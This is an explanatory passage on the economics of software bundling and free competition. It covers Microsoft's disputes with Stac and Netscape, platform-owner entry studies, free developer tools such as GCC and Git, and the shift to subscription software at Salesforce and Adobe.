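The companies settled later in 1994. Microsoft paid Stac $43 million in royalties, about seven times Stac's sales in that fiscal first quarter, and invested $39.9 million in the company. But the patents covered a method of compression, not the idea of including it in an operating system. Microsoft removed DoubleSpace from American copies of MS-DOS, replaced it within months with a version that used a different method, and kept compression in its consumer versions of Windows until 2000. Stac dissolved in 2002.

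### Why a seller combines two programs

A company can earn more by selling two programs together, even if neither improves the other. Economists call this bundling. George Stigler used the argument in 1963 to explain why studios sold films to cinemas in blocks. Suppose two buyers value two programs as follows.

| | Program A | Program B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | $80 | $20 | $100 |
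| Second buyer | $20 | $80 | $100 |

If the company sells the programs separately at $80 each, each buyer takes one and the company earns $160. At $20 each, both buyers take both programs, but the company earns only $80. If it sells the pair for $100, both buyers take it and the company earns $200. Bundling also puts four copies into use instead of the two sold at $80, and the extra copies cost almost nothing to make.

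The gain depends on the buyers having different tastes. If the first buyer valued each program at $80 and the second valued each at $20, the company could earn at most $160 with or without a bundle.

The outlook is much worse for a company that sells only one of the programs. Suppose Stacker is worth $80 to a customer who has no other compression program, and the version built into MS-DOS is worth $70. A customer who already has the built-in version gains only $10 by adding Stacker, so Stac can charge at most $10. If the customer values the effort of installing it at $4, the limit falls to $6. As AI companies add office and design functions to their assistants, sellers of office and design programs may face the same limit.

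With 100,000 customers, a fall in price from $80 to $10 reduces revenue from $8 million to $1 million. If the next version costs $2 million to develop, the seller will abandon it, even though every customer thinks the product is better than the built-in one.

But customers differ. Suppose 20 in every 100 have a special need and value the separate product at $60 more than the built-in version. Selling to all 100 at $10 earns $1,000, while selling to those 20 at $60 earns $1,200. The seller earns more by raising its price, even though it loses most of its customers.

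### Navigator and Internet Explorer

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. According to the 1999 findings of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Netscape earned a significant part of its revenue from browser licences. Microsoft planned to sell its browser in a package of extras for Windows 95, but then decided to give it away. Netscape stopped charging for Navigator in January 1998.

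In the court's view, Microsoft's main motive was to protect Windows rather than to earn extra revenue from a bundle. People bought Windows largely because so many programs ran on it. If developers wrote programs for Navigator instead, they would work on any computer that had Navigator, and customers would have less reason to choose Windows. The court accepted that Microsoft might have made its browser free anyway, since IBM had announced in 1994 that its own operating system would include one at no extra charge.

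But Microsoft also spent over $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer, paid the internet provider America Online (AOL) for each subscriber it converted to the browser, and threatened to stop developing Office for Apple's computers unless Apple favoured Internet Explorer. Except briefly in 1997, it refused to let PC makers ship Windows 95 without Internet Explorer. They could add Navigator, but a second browser meant more testing and more calls from confused customers.

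These channels mattered because most people used whichever browser came with their computer or internet subscription. Netscape could still send discs by post, but recipients used fewer than 2% of mass-mailed discs as intended. If a disc cost $1 to make and post, each new user would have cost Netscape more than $50.

The table shows estimates of each browser's share of use. Microsoft executives cited the 1996 and November 1997 figures. The others come from AdKnowledge, a company that delivered advertisements to websites and recorded which browser displayed them.

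| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Over 80% | About 5% |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% |

The last row probably understates Microsoft's lead, because AdKnowledge undercounted AOL's subscribers, most of whom used Internet Explorer. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, relied instead on a survey in which Navigator's share stayed at 55% or 56% through most of 1997. The court rejected the survey because many respondents had misunderstood the questions, and because Microsoft's own planners had estimated Navigator's share at above 80% in August 1996.

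Internet Explorer led among new users sooner than the totals suggest. In the second half of 1997, 57% of people new to browsing used Internet Explorer and 39% used Navigator. As with spreadsheets, the market was growing fast enough for a challenger to win without persuading many existing users to switch.

Unlike Excel, which won most of its reviews years before it led in sales, Internet Explorer didn't have to be better than its rival to gain users. Its rise accelerated after version 3.0 in late 1996, which roughly matched Navigator, and even a year later reviewers were about evenly divided between the two. Once the browsers were similar, few people saw a reason to install the one they didn't have.

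The court concluded that including the browser in Windows had probably helped Microsoft overtake Netscape, but that Microsoft could not have done so as quickly without its other deals and restrictions. The court didn't estimate how much each contributed, so the case can't show what bundling alone would have done.

### The 2001 appeal

In June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications. A year later, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit cancelled the break-up in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). It also reversed the ruling that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, but upheld part of the ruling that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

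The appeal judges also sent back the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows. The lower court had ruled the tie illegal without weighing its benefits against its harms, and the judges thought that approach unsuitable for this kind of software. The Justice Department then dropped the claim and settled, so no court made a final ruling on it.

The appeal judges assigned the case to a new judge because the first had given secret interviews to reporters, though they found no evidence of actual bias. They also observed that six years had passed since the earliest disputed conduct, a very long time in the computer industry. Netscape had agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998, before the trial ended.

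### More users, but fewer sales

Web browsing kept growing as Navigator declined as a product people paid for. Navigator's user base in the United States grew from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998, according to an estimate AOL used, even as its share of use fell from about 80% to about 50%. If its share of users was the same as its share of use, the total number of browser users rose from about 19 million to 66 million.

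Many of these people would have gone online anyway. But the District Court found that Microsoft's free browser had made the web cheaper to use and pushed Netscape to improve Navigator. It also found that Microsoft had harmed consumers, including businesses that wanted computers without a browser, and had harmed competition that might have produced better software. Microsoft could fund its browser from Windows profits, while Netscape cut back on improvements as its browser revenue fell.

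MS-DOS 6 brought disk compression to many people who had never bought Stacker, but disks then became so cheap that few needed it. Microsoft left DoubleSpace's successor out of Windows XP in 2001. Stacker's customers had wanted more space, and a larger disk gave them that without special software. Stacker's sales would therefore probably have declined even if Microsoft had never entered the market, though later.

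### How other developers respond

Companies that own a platform, such as a phone's operating system, still add features that compete with other developers' products. Apple has done this so often that developers call it "Sherlocking", after its search program Sherlock took over functions from a rival called Watson. Developers who expect such a move may stop improving their products, which would hurt users even if the built-in feature is free.

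Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, found some support for this concern. They used Apple's moves as a signal that Google might enter a market. Apple competed with iPhone developers in 31 cases between 2007 and 2015, and Google entered the same market in 84% of them, usually after Apple. Android developers therefore have reason to expect a feature from Google when Apple adds one.

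The study covered three such features: a flashlight, a podcast player, and Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app. Wen and Zhu compared the affected Android developers with others in the same app categories, before and after Apple's move. They measured innovation by app updates. Affected developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They also updated their other apps 4% more and released 3% to 10% more new apps. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%.

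*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) studied Google's actual entry into photography and found the opposite of the main result. Google released its Photos app in May 2015 without advance notice. The study followed a random sample of 6,620 Android apps and compared photography apps with similar apps in unaffected categories. It identified major updates from developers' release notes, and its 2016 draft used data from three months before and after the launch. Major updates became 9.6% more likely for the photography apps, and developers also released more new ones.

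Foerderer and colleagues argue that this happened because Google Photos made more people interested in photography apps, including other companies' apps. They found little sign that developers were simply trying to keep up with Google. The effect was stronger for larger developers with a wider range of apps.

The type of product is a more likely explanation for the studies' disagreement than the difference between threatened and actual entry. A built-in flashlight leaves almost nothing for a separate flashlight app to do, but a photography app can offer filters or specialised editing tools that Google Photos lacks. The difference between threat and entry can't fully explain the disagreement, because *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), an earlier draft of Wen and Zhu's study, found that developers cut back further once Google had entered. Three narrow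 markets and one broad one are too few to confirm that the type of product is the reason.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) examines 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple entered a market with existing apps, using similar Android apps for comparison. The number of new competing apps fell by about 22%, but existing apps were no more likely to leave the App Store. Ratings and apparent demand rose for apps that differed from Apple's product, while those most like it did not gain and may have declined.

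Existing apps also became 5.8 percentage points less likely to be free, and their average price, initially $0.75, rose by $0.42. One of several explanations Leyden considers possible is that customers who want something cheap can use the built-in version, while those who remain will pay for what it lacks. The seller in the earlier example had the same reason to charge more. A few markets accounted for most of the price increase, and features built into the operating system affected prices much more than separate Apple apps did.

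These results don't show that most products remain viable. Leyden's price figures cover only apps that stayed in the store for nine months after Apple's entry, and an abandoned app can remain listed for years. Updates are also a poor guide to income. In another comparison of the two platforms, Jamison, Tecza and Wang found that Apple's new apps helped other developers, while Google's left them with fewer users.

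### Why people still pay for antivirus software

MS-DOS 6 included a virus scanner as well as DoubleSpace, and Windows has had a full antivirus program since Windows 8 in 2012. Companies still sell Norton and McAfee to consumers, and many businesses pay for other security software.

One reason is that a virus scanner needs constant updates to recognise new threats, while a compression program that works today will still work next year. The scanner in MS-DOS 6 became less useful every month unless its owner obtained new virus lists, so a company that specialised in updates had something to sell. This advantage shrank once Microsoft began updating its own scanner over the internet.

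A small difference in quality can also be worth a lot. Suppose an infection would cost a small firm $50,000, and the yearly chance of one is 2% with the built-in scanner and 1% with a paid one. The paid scanner is then worth up to $500 a year. Larger firms also need to monitor hundreds of computers from one place, which the scanner on a single PC can't do.

However, buyers can seldom check such percentages, so sales don't prove that the paid product is better. PC makers install trial versions on new computers, and many subscriptions renew automatically. Antivirus companies therefore benefit, as Internet Explorer did, from people's habit of keeping the software they already have.

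Independent password managers have a clearer advantage. Apple and Google offer free ones, but each works best with its own company's products. Someone with an iPhone, a Windows PC at work and a different browser on each may pay for a program such as 1Password that works the same way on all of them. Businesses also pay to share passwords within a team and to withdraw access when someone leaves. The District Court found that companies in the 1990s similarly wanted one browser for all their types of computer. A platform owner has little reason to meet that demand fully, because it would make it easier for customers to leave.

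## Free developer tools and the paid ones they replaced

Netscape lost its browser sales to Microsoft, which could afford to give its browser away. Sellers of programming tools also faced competition from their own customers, who could write the tools themselves. From the 1980s programmers did so, and they released much of their work as open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share without paying.

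Most programmers now use free compilers, editors and version control. The price of these tools has fallen to zero or close to it, and the business of selling them has largely disappeared. Most of the companies that sold them have left the market, and the money has moved to related services such as hosting and support. These were successions rather than category replacements, because the free tools are the same kind of product as the paid ones.

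### GCC and LLVM

Paid compilers were getting cheaper before free ones arrived. In 1983, when rival compilers typically cost hundreds of dollars, the Californian company Borland launched Turbo Pascal at $49.95, though it could raise the price at any time.

Richard Stallman, a former programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted an operating system that nobody could restrict in this way. In 1984 he started work on one, called GNU, and in 1987 he released its C compiler, GCC. Under GCC's licence, anyone who distributed an improved version had to offer the source code on the same terms. A company could charge for a copy, but it couldn't stop the buyer from giving copies away. When the computer maker Sun began charging separately for its C compiler in the early 1990s, many of its customers installed GCC instead.

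GCC's structure reduced the work needed to extend it. It has a front end for each programming language and a back end for each type of processor, connected by a shared internal format. Supporting 5 languages on 10 processors would take 50 separate compilers, but GCC does it with 5 front ends and 10 back ends. A chip maker that paid for one new back end therefore got compilers for several languages.

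LLVM, which Chris Lattner and Vikram Adve started at the University of Illinois in 2000, took this further by splitting the compiler into components that other programs can use. Apple hired Lattner in 2005. It wanted to build parts of a compiler into its programming environment, for instance to mark mistakes as the programmer types, and LLVM's licence also let companies keep their changes private. In 2021 Intel announced that it was moving its C and C++ compilers to LLVM. Microsoft still develops a separate C++ compiler, but individuals and small teams can use it for free. There is no good sales series for paid compilers, so how much revenue they lost is unknown.

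### Borland and the free programming environments

Turbo Pascal combined a compiler with an editor, and later versions added a debugger for tracing mistakes. Programmers call such a combination an integrated development environment, or IDE. Turbo Pascal's maker, Borland, also sold databases and the spreadsheet Quattro, and its revenue exceeded $450 million a year in the early 1990s.

Borland's decline began before it faced serious competition from free software. It sold Quattro in 1994, its databases lost customers, and its programming tools had to compete with Microsoft's paid tools, Visual Basic and Visual C++. Free competition became serious in November 2001, when IBM released Eclipse, a development environment used mainly for Java. IBM valued the code it gave away at $40 million. By 2007, Borland had rebuilt JBuilder, its paid Java environment, on top of Eclipse.

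Borland put its tools business up for sale in 2006, failed to find a buyer, and turned it into a separate unit called CodeGear. In May 2008 Embarcadero, a supplier of database tools, agreed to buy the unit for about $23 million, which Desmond (2008), in *Borland Finally Finds a Buyer for CodeGear*, called a "fire-sale price". In a blog post, DragonSoft's *News of the day* (2008), a software developer recalled an original figure of more than $100 million.

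| Part of Borland | Revenue, first quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Tools for managing software projects | $32.4 million |
| Software for running applications | $13.7 million |
| CodeGear (programming tools) | $12.2 million |
| Total | $58.3 million |

At that rate, Borland's revenue was about $233 million a year, around half its level in the early 1990s even before adjusting for inflation. Embarcadero paid less for CodeGear than the unit's revenue for six months. The low price doesn't reflect only the effect of Eclipse, because Borland was struggling when it sold. Methods and Tools' *Borland (Finally) Sells CodeGear to Embarcadero* (2008) reported that Borland announced a quarterly loss of $22.3 million on the same day as the sale.

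Borland's remaining business depended on Eclipse, the free product. Its *Strategic Developer Report*, presented to the Eclipse Foundation in December 2008, listed several Borland products built on Eclipse and noted that the company chaired the project's planning council.

Microsoft released Visual Studio Code, a free code editor, in 2015. The table lists the most-used development environments from Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), which received more than 49,000 responses.

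| Environment | Share of respondents | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | 75.9% | Free |
| Visual Studio | 29% | Free for individuals and small teams, otherwise paid |
| Notepad++ | 27.4% | Free |
| IntelliJ IDEA | 27.1% | Basic features free, others paid |
| Vim | 24.3% | Free |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many programmers use several environments. Respondents are volunteers who know the Stack Overflow website, so the exact figures may not hold for all programmers, but a lead this large probably does.

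### BitKeeper and Git

A version control system records every change to a project's files, so programmers can see who changed what, undo mistakes and combine their work. Free systems existed long before Git. The best known was CVS, which kept the official history on one central server. This suited small teams but not the thousands of people who work on Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991.

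BitKeeper gave each programmer a full copy of the history and was much better at merging changes. Its creator, Larry McVoy, designed it partly for Torvalds, who adopted it in February 2002 (Webster, 2005, *KernelTrap No More Free BitKeeper*). McVoy's company, BitMover, let open-source projects use it for free, but with conditions. The program sent a record of each project's changes to BitMover, and users of the free version could not contribute to any competing system (Willis, 2016, *BitKeeper goes open source*).

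Other customers paid a lot. In October 2002 Schmiedehausen (2002), who ran a small German firm, posted to the Linux developers' mailing list that the prices were $1,920 to $2,490 per user per year, or $4,230 to $5,220 to buy. He wrote that a small firm would spend about $25,000, enough to pay a very good developer for six months. McVoy (2002) agreed that a team of three to five should use CVS, and that next to a free product "we're infinitely expensive". But a team of 60 engineers who cost $100,000 each would cost $6 million, he argued, so a productivity gain of 1.5% would cover the $90,000 they would pay each year.

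The free arrangement broke down in early 2005. In February Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer, wrote a tool that could extract data from BitKeeper. He told Barr in *BitKeeper and Linux* that he had never used BitKeeper and so had never accepted its licence. McVoy considered Tridgell's work reverse engineering and feared that the tool would corrupt some of the more than 10,000 copies of the Linux history. Repairing one earlier case of corruption had cost $35,000. The free version was also costing BitMover about $500,000 a year.

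On 5 April BitMover (2005) announced that it would replace the free version with a much more limited program. It claimed more than 60,000 users worldwide and said commercial users outnumbered open-source ones. If 30,000 commercial users had each paid the $1,500 a year that McVoy quoted, BitMover would have earned $45 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with its concern about $500,000, so the count probably included many discounted or one-off licences.

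The Linux developers had three months to move. Torvalds (2005) told them not to blame BitMover and described life without BitKeeper as "a gray and bleak world". The most promising free alternative, Monotone, was too slow for a project as large as Linux, so he wrote his own system, Git. In GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025), he recalled that he stored the first version in Git itself on 7 April and could use it for Linux about ten days later. The ten days often cited as the time it took to replace BitKeeper exclude the four months he had been thinking about the design and the three years of using BitKeeper that he had learned from. The first version was also so bare that he had to type some of its internal codes by hand. After a few months he passed the project to Junio Hamano, who still ran it twenty years later.

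Git took years to become dominant. In 2010, 60% of open-source projects used Subversion, a free successor to CVS, and 26% used CVS, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. Git's share more than doubled over the next two years, but only to 28%. These counts may lag behind actual use if they include abandoned projects. RhodeCode's *Version Control Systems Popularity in 2025* reproduces Stack Overflow survey figures showing that by 2022 about 94% of respondents used Git and 5% used Subversion. Many of Git's users had therefore switched from another free system rather than a paid one.

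BitMover sold BitKeeper until 2016, when it had about two years of money left and released the program as open source. McVoy explained that Git and GitHub, the largest website for storing Git projects, had all the market share. He still thought BitKeeper was easier to use, and he may have been right, but that was no longer enough to sell it. Suppose BitKeeper made his 60-person team 5% more productive than CVS did, and Git made it 4.5% more productive. BitKeeper's advantage over Git would be worth 0.5% of $6 million, or $30,000 a year, but BitKeeper cost $90,000. Similarly, once MS-DOS included disk compression, Stacker could charge only for what it added to the built-in version.

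### Why companies pay for tools they give away

McVoy joked in 2016 that he had never found the step between giving a product away and making a profit. BitMover sold little besides BitKeeper, whereas IBM, Apple and Microsoft had what economists call complements, other products that became more valuable when programming tools were cheap.

Suppose a company could earn $10 million a year by selling a programming tool, and it also runs a cloud service that makes $200 a year from each customer. If giving the tool away brings in 80,000 more cloud customers, the company earns $16 million instead. It should give the tool away whenever

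m × q > R

where m is the profit per extra customer of the other product, q is the number of extra customers, and R is the profit it gives up on the tool.

IBM sold computers and the software that large companies used to run Java programs, so it gained when more people wrote in Java. Apple needs programmers to write apps for its phones and computers. Microsoft's free editor makes it easier to write programs for its Azure cloud service, although the editor works just as well for programs that run on Amazon's cloud.

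An open-source tool also benefits a company's rivals, so a company will fund one alone only if its own share of the gain exceeds the cost. If a tool costs $10 million a year to develop and adds $40 million a year to its industry's profits, a company with 30% of the market gains $12 million and would pay for it, while a company with 10% gains $4 million and would not. But four companies with 10% each could split the cost, paying $2.5 million each, and each would still gain $1.5 million. This helps explain why IBM moved Eclipse to an independent foundation in 2004, with other companies as paying members.

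These companies don't publish figures that would show whether a particular free tool paid for itself. They may also have acted partly to weaken a competitor. Eclipse took customers from Borland and gave Java programmers an alternative to Microsoft's tools.

### Why individuals contribute

Many contributors to open-source software have no product to sell. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers contribute if the benefits exceed the value of what they could have done instead. Some benefits are immediate, such as fixing a fault that gets in the way of the programmer's own work. Good work can also lead later to a better job or the respect of other programmers.

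Lerner and Tirole expected the later benefits to be stronger in open source than inside a company. An outsider can read the code, see who wrote it and judge how hard the problem was, while a company's customers see only the finished program. By the same reasoning, contributors would neglect work that impresses few other programmers, such as making a program easy for beginners to use.

Git fits parts of this account. Torvalds wrote it for his own use and lost interest once it did what he needed, but he was already too famous to need it for his career. Users complained for years that it was hard to learn. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 open-source developers and reported in 2005 that enjoyment of the work, a motive Lerner and Tirole played down, most strongly influenced how much time people gave. About 40% of those developers were paid for their open-source work, so individual and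 company motives often apply to the same person.

### What open-source software would cost to replace

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, tried to put a price on all this work. They identified widely used open-source code from scans of companies' programs and websites, then estimated the labour needed to write it again with a standard model called COCOMO II. In its usual form, the model gives

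person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.1

A package of 100,000 lines would take about 465 person-months. At $5,000 a month, rewriting it would cost $2.3 million.

Rewriting each open-source package once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Open Path's *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* points out that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, also sponsored the research behind these estimates.

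The second total is about 2,100 times the first because it counts the same work again for each company. If 1,000 companies used the package in the example, the method would value it at $2.3 billion. But without open source, most of them would have bought it from a vendor, which could write it once, charge each company $5,000 and take in $5 million. The $8.8 trillion therefore measures how widely companies share the code, not what they would lose without it. It also covers mainly the components that go into programs, so it is of little use for estimating the value of GCC or Git.

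According to the abstract that Willison (2024) quotes, an estimated 5% of free software developers created 96% of the value to users. If so, the supply of free software depends on the motives of a fairly small group, and a few employers could greatly affect it by deciding to pay for the work.

### What programmers still pay for

JetBrains, a company founded in Prague in 2000, still sells programming environments, including IntelliJ IDEA. By McVoy's arithmetic, a small gain in output justifies the price. If a subscription costs $600 a year and a programmer costs $200,000, the tool has to raise output by only 0.3% over the free alternative, or about six hours of work a year. JetBrains has given away a basic edition since 2009, which lets programmers learn the product before an employer pays for the full one. More recently, AI tools have brought back paid subscriptions on a larger scale. JetBrains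 (2026) estimated that 21% of developers used one of these tools, GitHub Copilot, in mid-2026.

Some older paid tools survive where the free ones are poor substitutes. Video game studios often pay for the version control system Perforce because Git handles very large art files poorly. Embarcadero still sells Delphi, the successor to Turbo Pascal, partly to companies with old Delphi programs that would be expensive to rewrite.

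Large organisations also pay for support. Cygnus, founded in 1989, sold support for GCC and other free tools, and the Linux company Red Hat bought it in 1999. Red Hat's customers pay for tested versions, security fixes and someone to call when a system fails. IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for $34 billion.

Hosting code has become another large business. The Git program is free, but a team that wants to share its work needs a server, backups and control over who can see the code. GitHub has provided these since 2008 and charges companies for features such as central management of users. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for $7.5 billion, more than 300 times what Embarcadero had paid for Borland's programming tools.

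Torvalds observed that Git makes basic hosting almost trivial, because every copy of a project is complete and a customer can easily take the code elsewhere. Bug reports and feature requests are harder to move because each hosting company has its own system for them. He would prefer a shared system, but he understands why the companies don't offer one, since their own systems give customers a reason to stay.

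## Subscription software and installed software

GitHub's customers pay to use a program that runs on GitHub's computers. Salesforce began selling business software this way in February 2000, eight years before GitHub opened. It sells a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which keeps track of a company's customers, sales and complaints. Although this product is software, Salesforce registered "The End of Software" as a trademark.

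### One copy for every customer

In the 1990s, a company that wanted a large CRM system had to buy servers, a database and licences, and have its own staff or consultants install everything. A major upgrade could mean repeating much of this work, so customers often stayed on old versions. The vendor had to support those versions on several types of computer. A vendor with five versions that each ran on four types of computer would have 20 combinations to test.

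Salesforce's *Form 10-K for the year ended January 31, 2006* (2006), the annual report that publicly traded American companies must file, describes a different design called multi-tenancy. All customers use the same version of the program and share its central databases. A simplified part of such a database might look like this.

| Customer | Contact | Value of sale |
|---|---|---|
| Avon Pumps | Rivera | $12,000 |
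| Bell Foods | Chen | $8,000 |
| Avon Pumps | Okafor | $30,000 |

When someone from Avon Pumps logs in, the program retrieves only the first and third rows. Customers can add fields or rearrange screens without changing the shared program, and they need only a web browser on their own computers. When Salesforce updates the program, every customer gets the new version immediately.

Other firms had already run business software for customers over the internet, but they typically kept a separate copy for each customer, often on its own server. This moved the work of running the program from the customer to the host without reducing it much, so c, the cost per customer in the formula F/n + c, stayed high. Salesforce, which ran one shared copy, spent an average of about $110 per user account on running and supporting its service in the year to January 2006, and took in about $900 per account.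 It spent far more on sales and marketing, which took 48% of its revenue, close to marketing's share of the price at Informatics.

When customers share one copy of a program, its failures affect all of them. Salesforce served all its customers from a single data centre on the American west coast, and CRN's *Salesforce Hits Earnings, Seeks To Put Outages In Past* (2006) reported that several outages that winter left customers "stranded and angry".

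### Salesforce and Siebel

Siebel Systems was the leading seller of installed CRM software. The table compares its revenue with Salesforce's, in millions of dollars. Salesforce's financial year ends in January, one month after Siebel's.

| Year | Siebel revenue | Salesforce revenue | Salesforce customers | Salesforce user accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2,085 | 22 | 3,500 | 53,000 |
| 2002 | 1,635 | 51 | 5,700 | 76,000 |
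| 2003 | 1,354 | 96 | 8,700 | 127,000 |
| 2004 | 1,340 | 176 | 13,900 | 227,000 |
| 2005 | – | 310 | 20,500 | 399,000 |

Salesforce can't have caused most of Siebel's decline. Between 2001 and 2004, Siebel's annual revenue fell by $745 million, while Salesforce's rose by $154 million, about a fifth as much. Salesforce's share of the decline could be somewhat higher than that, because a lost licence sale cost Siebel more at once than Salesforce earned from the same customer in its first year. But 60% of the fall came in 2002, when Salesforce's revenue grew by only $29 million. In its *Form 10-K* for 2004, Siebel blamed the weak economy and named custom-built applications as its primary competition. The timing supports Siebel's explanation, although companies often blame the economy for their own mistakes.

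The two companies also had different customers. When Siebel was sold, it had 4,000 customers with 3.4 million users, an average of 850 users per customer, compared with 19 at Salesforce. Among small businesses, Salesforce competed partly with simple contact lists based on Microsoft Outlook and Excel. Many of these firms could never have afforded to install a system like Siebel's.

Siebel launched its own hosted version in October 2003, more than three and a half years after Salesforce. In September 2005 Oracle, a database and business software company, agreed to buy Siebel for $5.85 billion, or $3.61 billion after subtracting Siebel's cash, according to Finextra's *Oracle to buy Siebel for $5.85bn*. Siebel's licence sales were erratic by then, and its *Form 10-Q* (2005) shows that they fell 41% in the first quarter from a year earlier. But destinationCRM (2005) reported total revenue of $960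 million for the first nine months, slightly more than the year before. Excluding cash, Oracle paid about 2.7 times Siebel's annual revenue, whereas Borland's programming tools had sold for less than six months' revenue.

Salesforce took several more years to pass Siebel's 2004 revenue. Salesforce's *2011 annual report* (2011) gives revenue of more than $1.6 billion and over 92,000 customers. Oracle still sells Siebel CRM, which customers can run on their own machines or in the cloud.

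### Why established vendors hesitate

If a vendor replaces a $1,200 licence with a subscription at $40 a month, a new customer pays $480 in the first year, 60% less than before. The vendor takes 30 months to collect the same $1,200.

For the whole company, the outcome depends on how many customers stay. The table shows revenue in millions of dollars if 1,000 new customers arrive at the start of each year.

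| Year | Licences | Subscriptions, nobody leaves | Subscriptions, 20% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.77 |
| Total | 7.20 | 10.08 | 7.32 |

If nobody leaves, annual revenue passes its old level in the third year, and the total catches up at the end of the fourth. If a fifth of customers leave each year, the total doesn't catch up until the sixth year. In the long run, a customer who pays a fee of A per year, with a probability d of leaving at the end of each year, brings in an average of

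A/d

With A = $480 and d = 0.2, this is $2,400, twice the price of the licence. The subscription brings in less than the licence if more than 40% of customers leave each year.

Licence vendors usually have other income to lose. Siebel earned 35% of its 2004 revenue from maintenance contracts, about 90% of which customers renewed. If the $1,200 licence also brings in $240 a year for maintenance, and the subscription includes that service, the subscription takes five years to bring in as much money instead of two and a half. Another 29% of Siebel's revenue came mainly from installing its software and training people to use it. Such services made up only 9% of Salesforce's revenue, because its customers had much less to install.

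This is a form of cannibalisation, the problem MARK IV caused inside Informatics. Salesforce had no licence sales to protect, but it had to pay its staff while subscriptions slowly added up. By January 2003 it had accumulated losses of $75 million, and it made its first annual profit the following year. Both new and established companies need investors who will wait for subscription income to grow, but an established company has to persuade investors who are used to profits.

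### Adobe's change to subscription

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, had to do that. It sold Photoshop and its other design programs together as Creative Suite, which customers bought once and could use indefinitely. In May 2012 it began offering the same programs by subscription as Creative Cloud. A year later it announced that it would keep selling the current suite, CS6, but only subscribers would get new versions.

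Adobe mainly changed how people paid for its software. The technical change was much smaller than at Salesforce. Subscribers still download Photoshop and run it on their own computers, although Creative Cloud adds online storage and other services.

The next table shows Adobe's revenue for the third quarter of each financial year, in millions of dollars, from its quarterly reports for 2013, 2015 and 2016. The figures cover the whole company, including online marketing services that Adobe already sold by subscription. The total also includes services and support.

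| Year | Products | Subscriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 810 | 173 | 1,081 |
| 2013 | 582 | 299 | 995 |
| 2014 | 349 | 547 | 1,005 |
| 2015 | 275 | 829 | 1,218 |
| 2016 | 181 | 1,169 | 1,464 |

Adobe's annual revenue fell from $4.40 billion in 2012 to $4.06 billion in 2013, according to its *Form 10-K*, and net income fell 65%, from $833 million to $290 million. Revenue rose to about $4.15 billion in 2014 and reached a record of about $4.8 billion in 2015.

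Tens of thousands of customers signed an online petition against the change in 2013. In its annual report for that year, Adobe acknowledged that customers might worry about future prices and about being able to open their files after a subscription ended. It also warned investors that hobbyists and small businesses might switch to competing or open-source programs.

The complaint about price was reasonable mainly for customers who rarely upgraded. A designer who bought a $1,200 suite every two years would save $120 a year by subscribing at $40 a month. One who kept the same suite for six years had been spending an average of $200 a year and would now pay $480. Customers who kept a suite that long were probably common. Early in 2013, 4.3 million of the 8.4 million suites in Adobe's installed base were older than CS6, though CS6 had been on sale for less than a year.

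Adobe's paid Creative Cloud subscriptions grew from 326,000 at the end of its 2012 financial year to 1,439,000 a year later (Taft, 2013, *Adobe Cloud Offerings Close 2013 Strong, Poised for Growth*). This growth doesn't show how many people preferred to subscribe, because customers had no other way to get a new version. The Register (2015) wrote that Adobe had moved its customers to the cloud "like they had any choice in the matter". Some newcomers did benefit from the lower initial price, and those who needed Photoshop for a single project could subscribe for a month.

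### How Adobe persuaded investors

Adobe told investors in advance that revenue would fall, and gave them other figures by which to judge the change. Its presentation of May 2013, Adobe (2013), listed the number of paid subscriptions at the end of each quarter and a measure called annualized recurring revenue (ARR). For individuals and small teams, Adobe calculated it as

ARR = subscriptions × average monthly revenue per subscription × 12

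Suppose a company sells 10,000 subscriptions at $40 a month at the start of the last month of its financial year. It reports $400,000 in revenue from them that year, but its ARR rises by $4.8 million. If it had sold 10,000 licences at $1,200 each, it would have reported $12 million immediately. An investor who looked only at revenue would think the month had gone badly, while the rise in ARR shows what the new customers will pay over the next 12 months if they all stay.

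In early 2013 Adobe had 479,000 subscriptions and $233 million in annualized recurring revenue (ARR) from its creative products, which implies about $40 per subscription per month. It set a target of about 4 million subscriptions by the end of 2015 and forecast that creative revenue would grow by more than 15% a year from 2014 to 2016. Investors could check its progress against these figures every quarter. Adobe's model assumed 1.25 million subscriptions at the end of 2013, and the actual number was 15% higher. Adobe reported creative ARR of $1.68 billion for 2014 and $2.60 billion for 2015.

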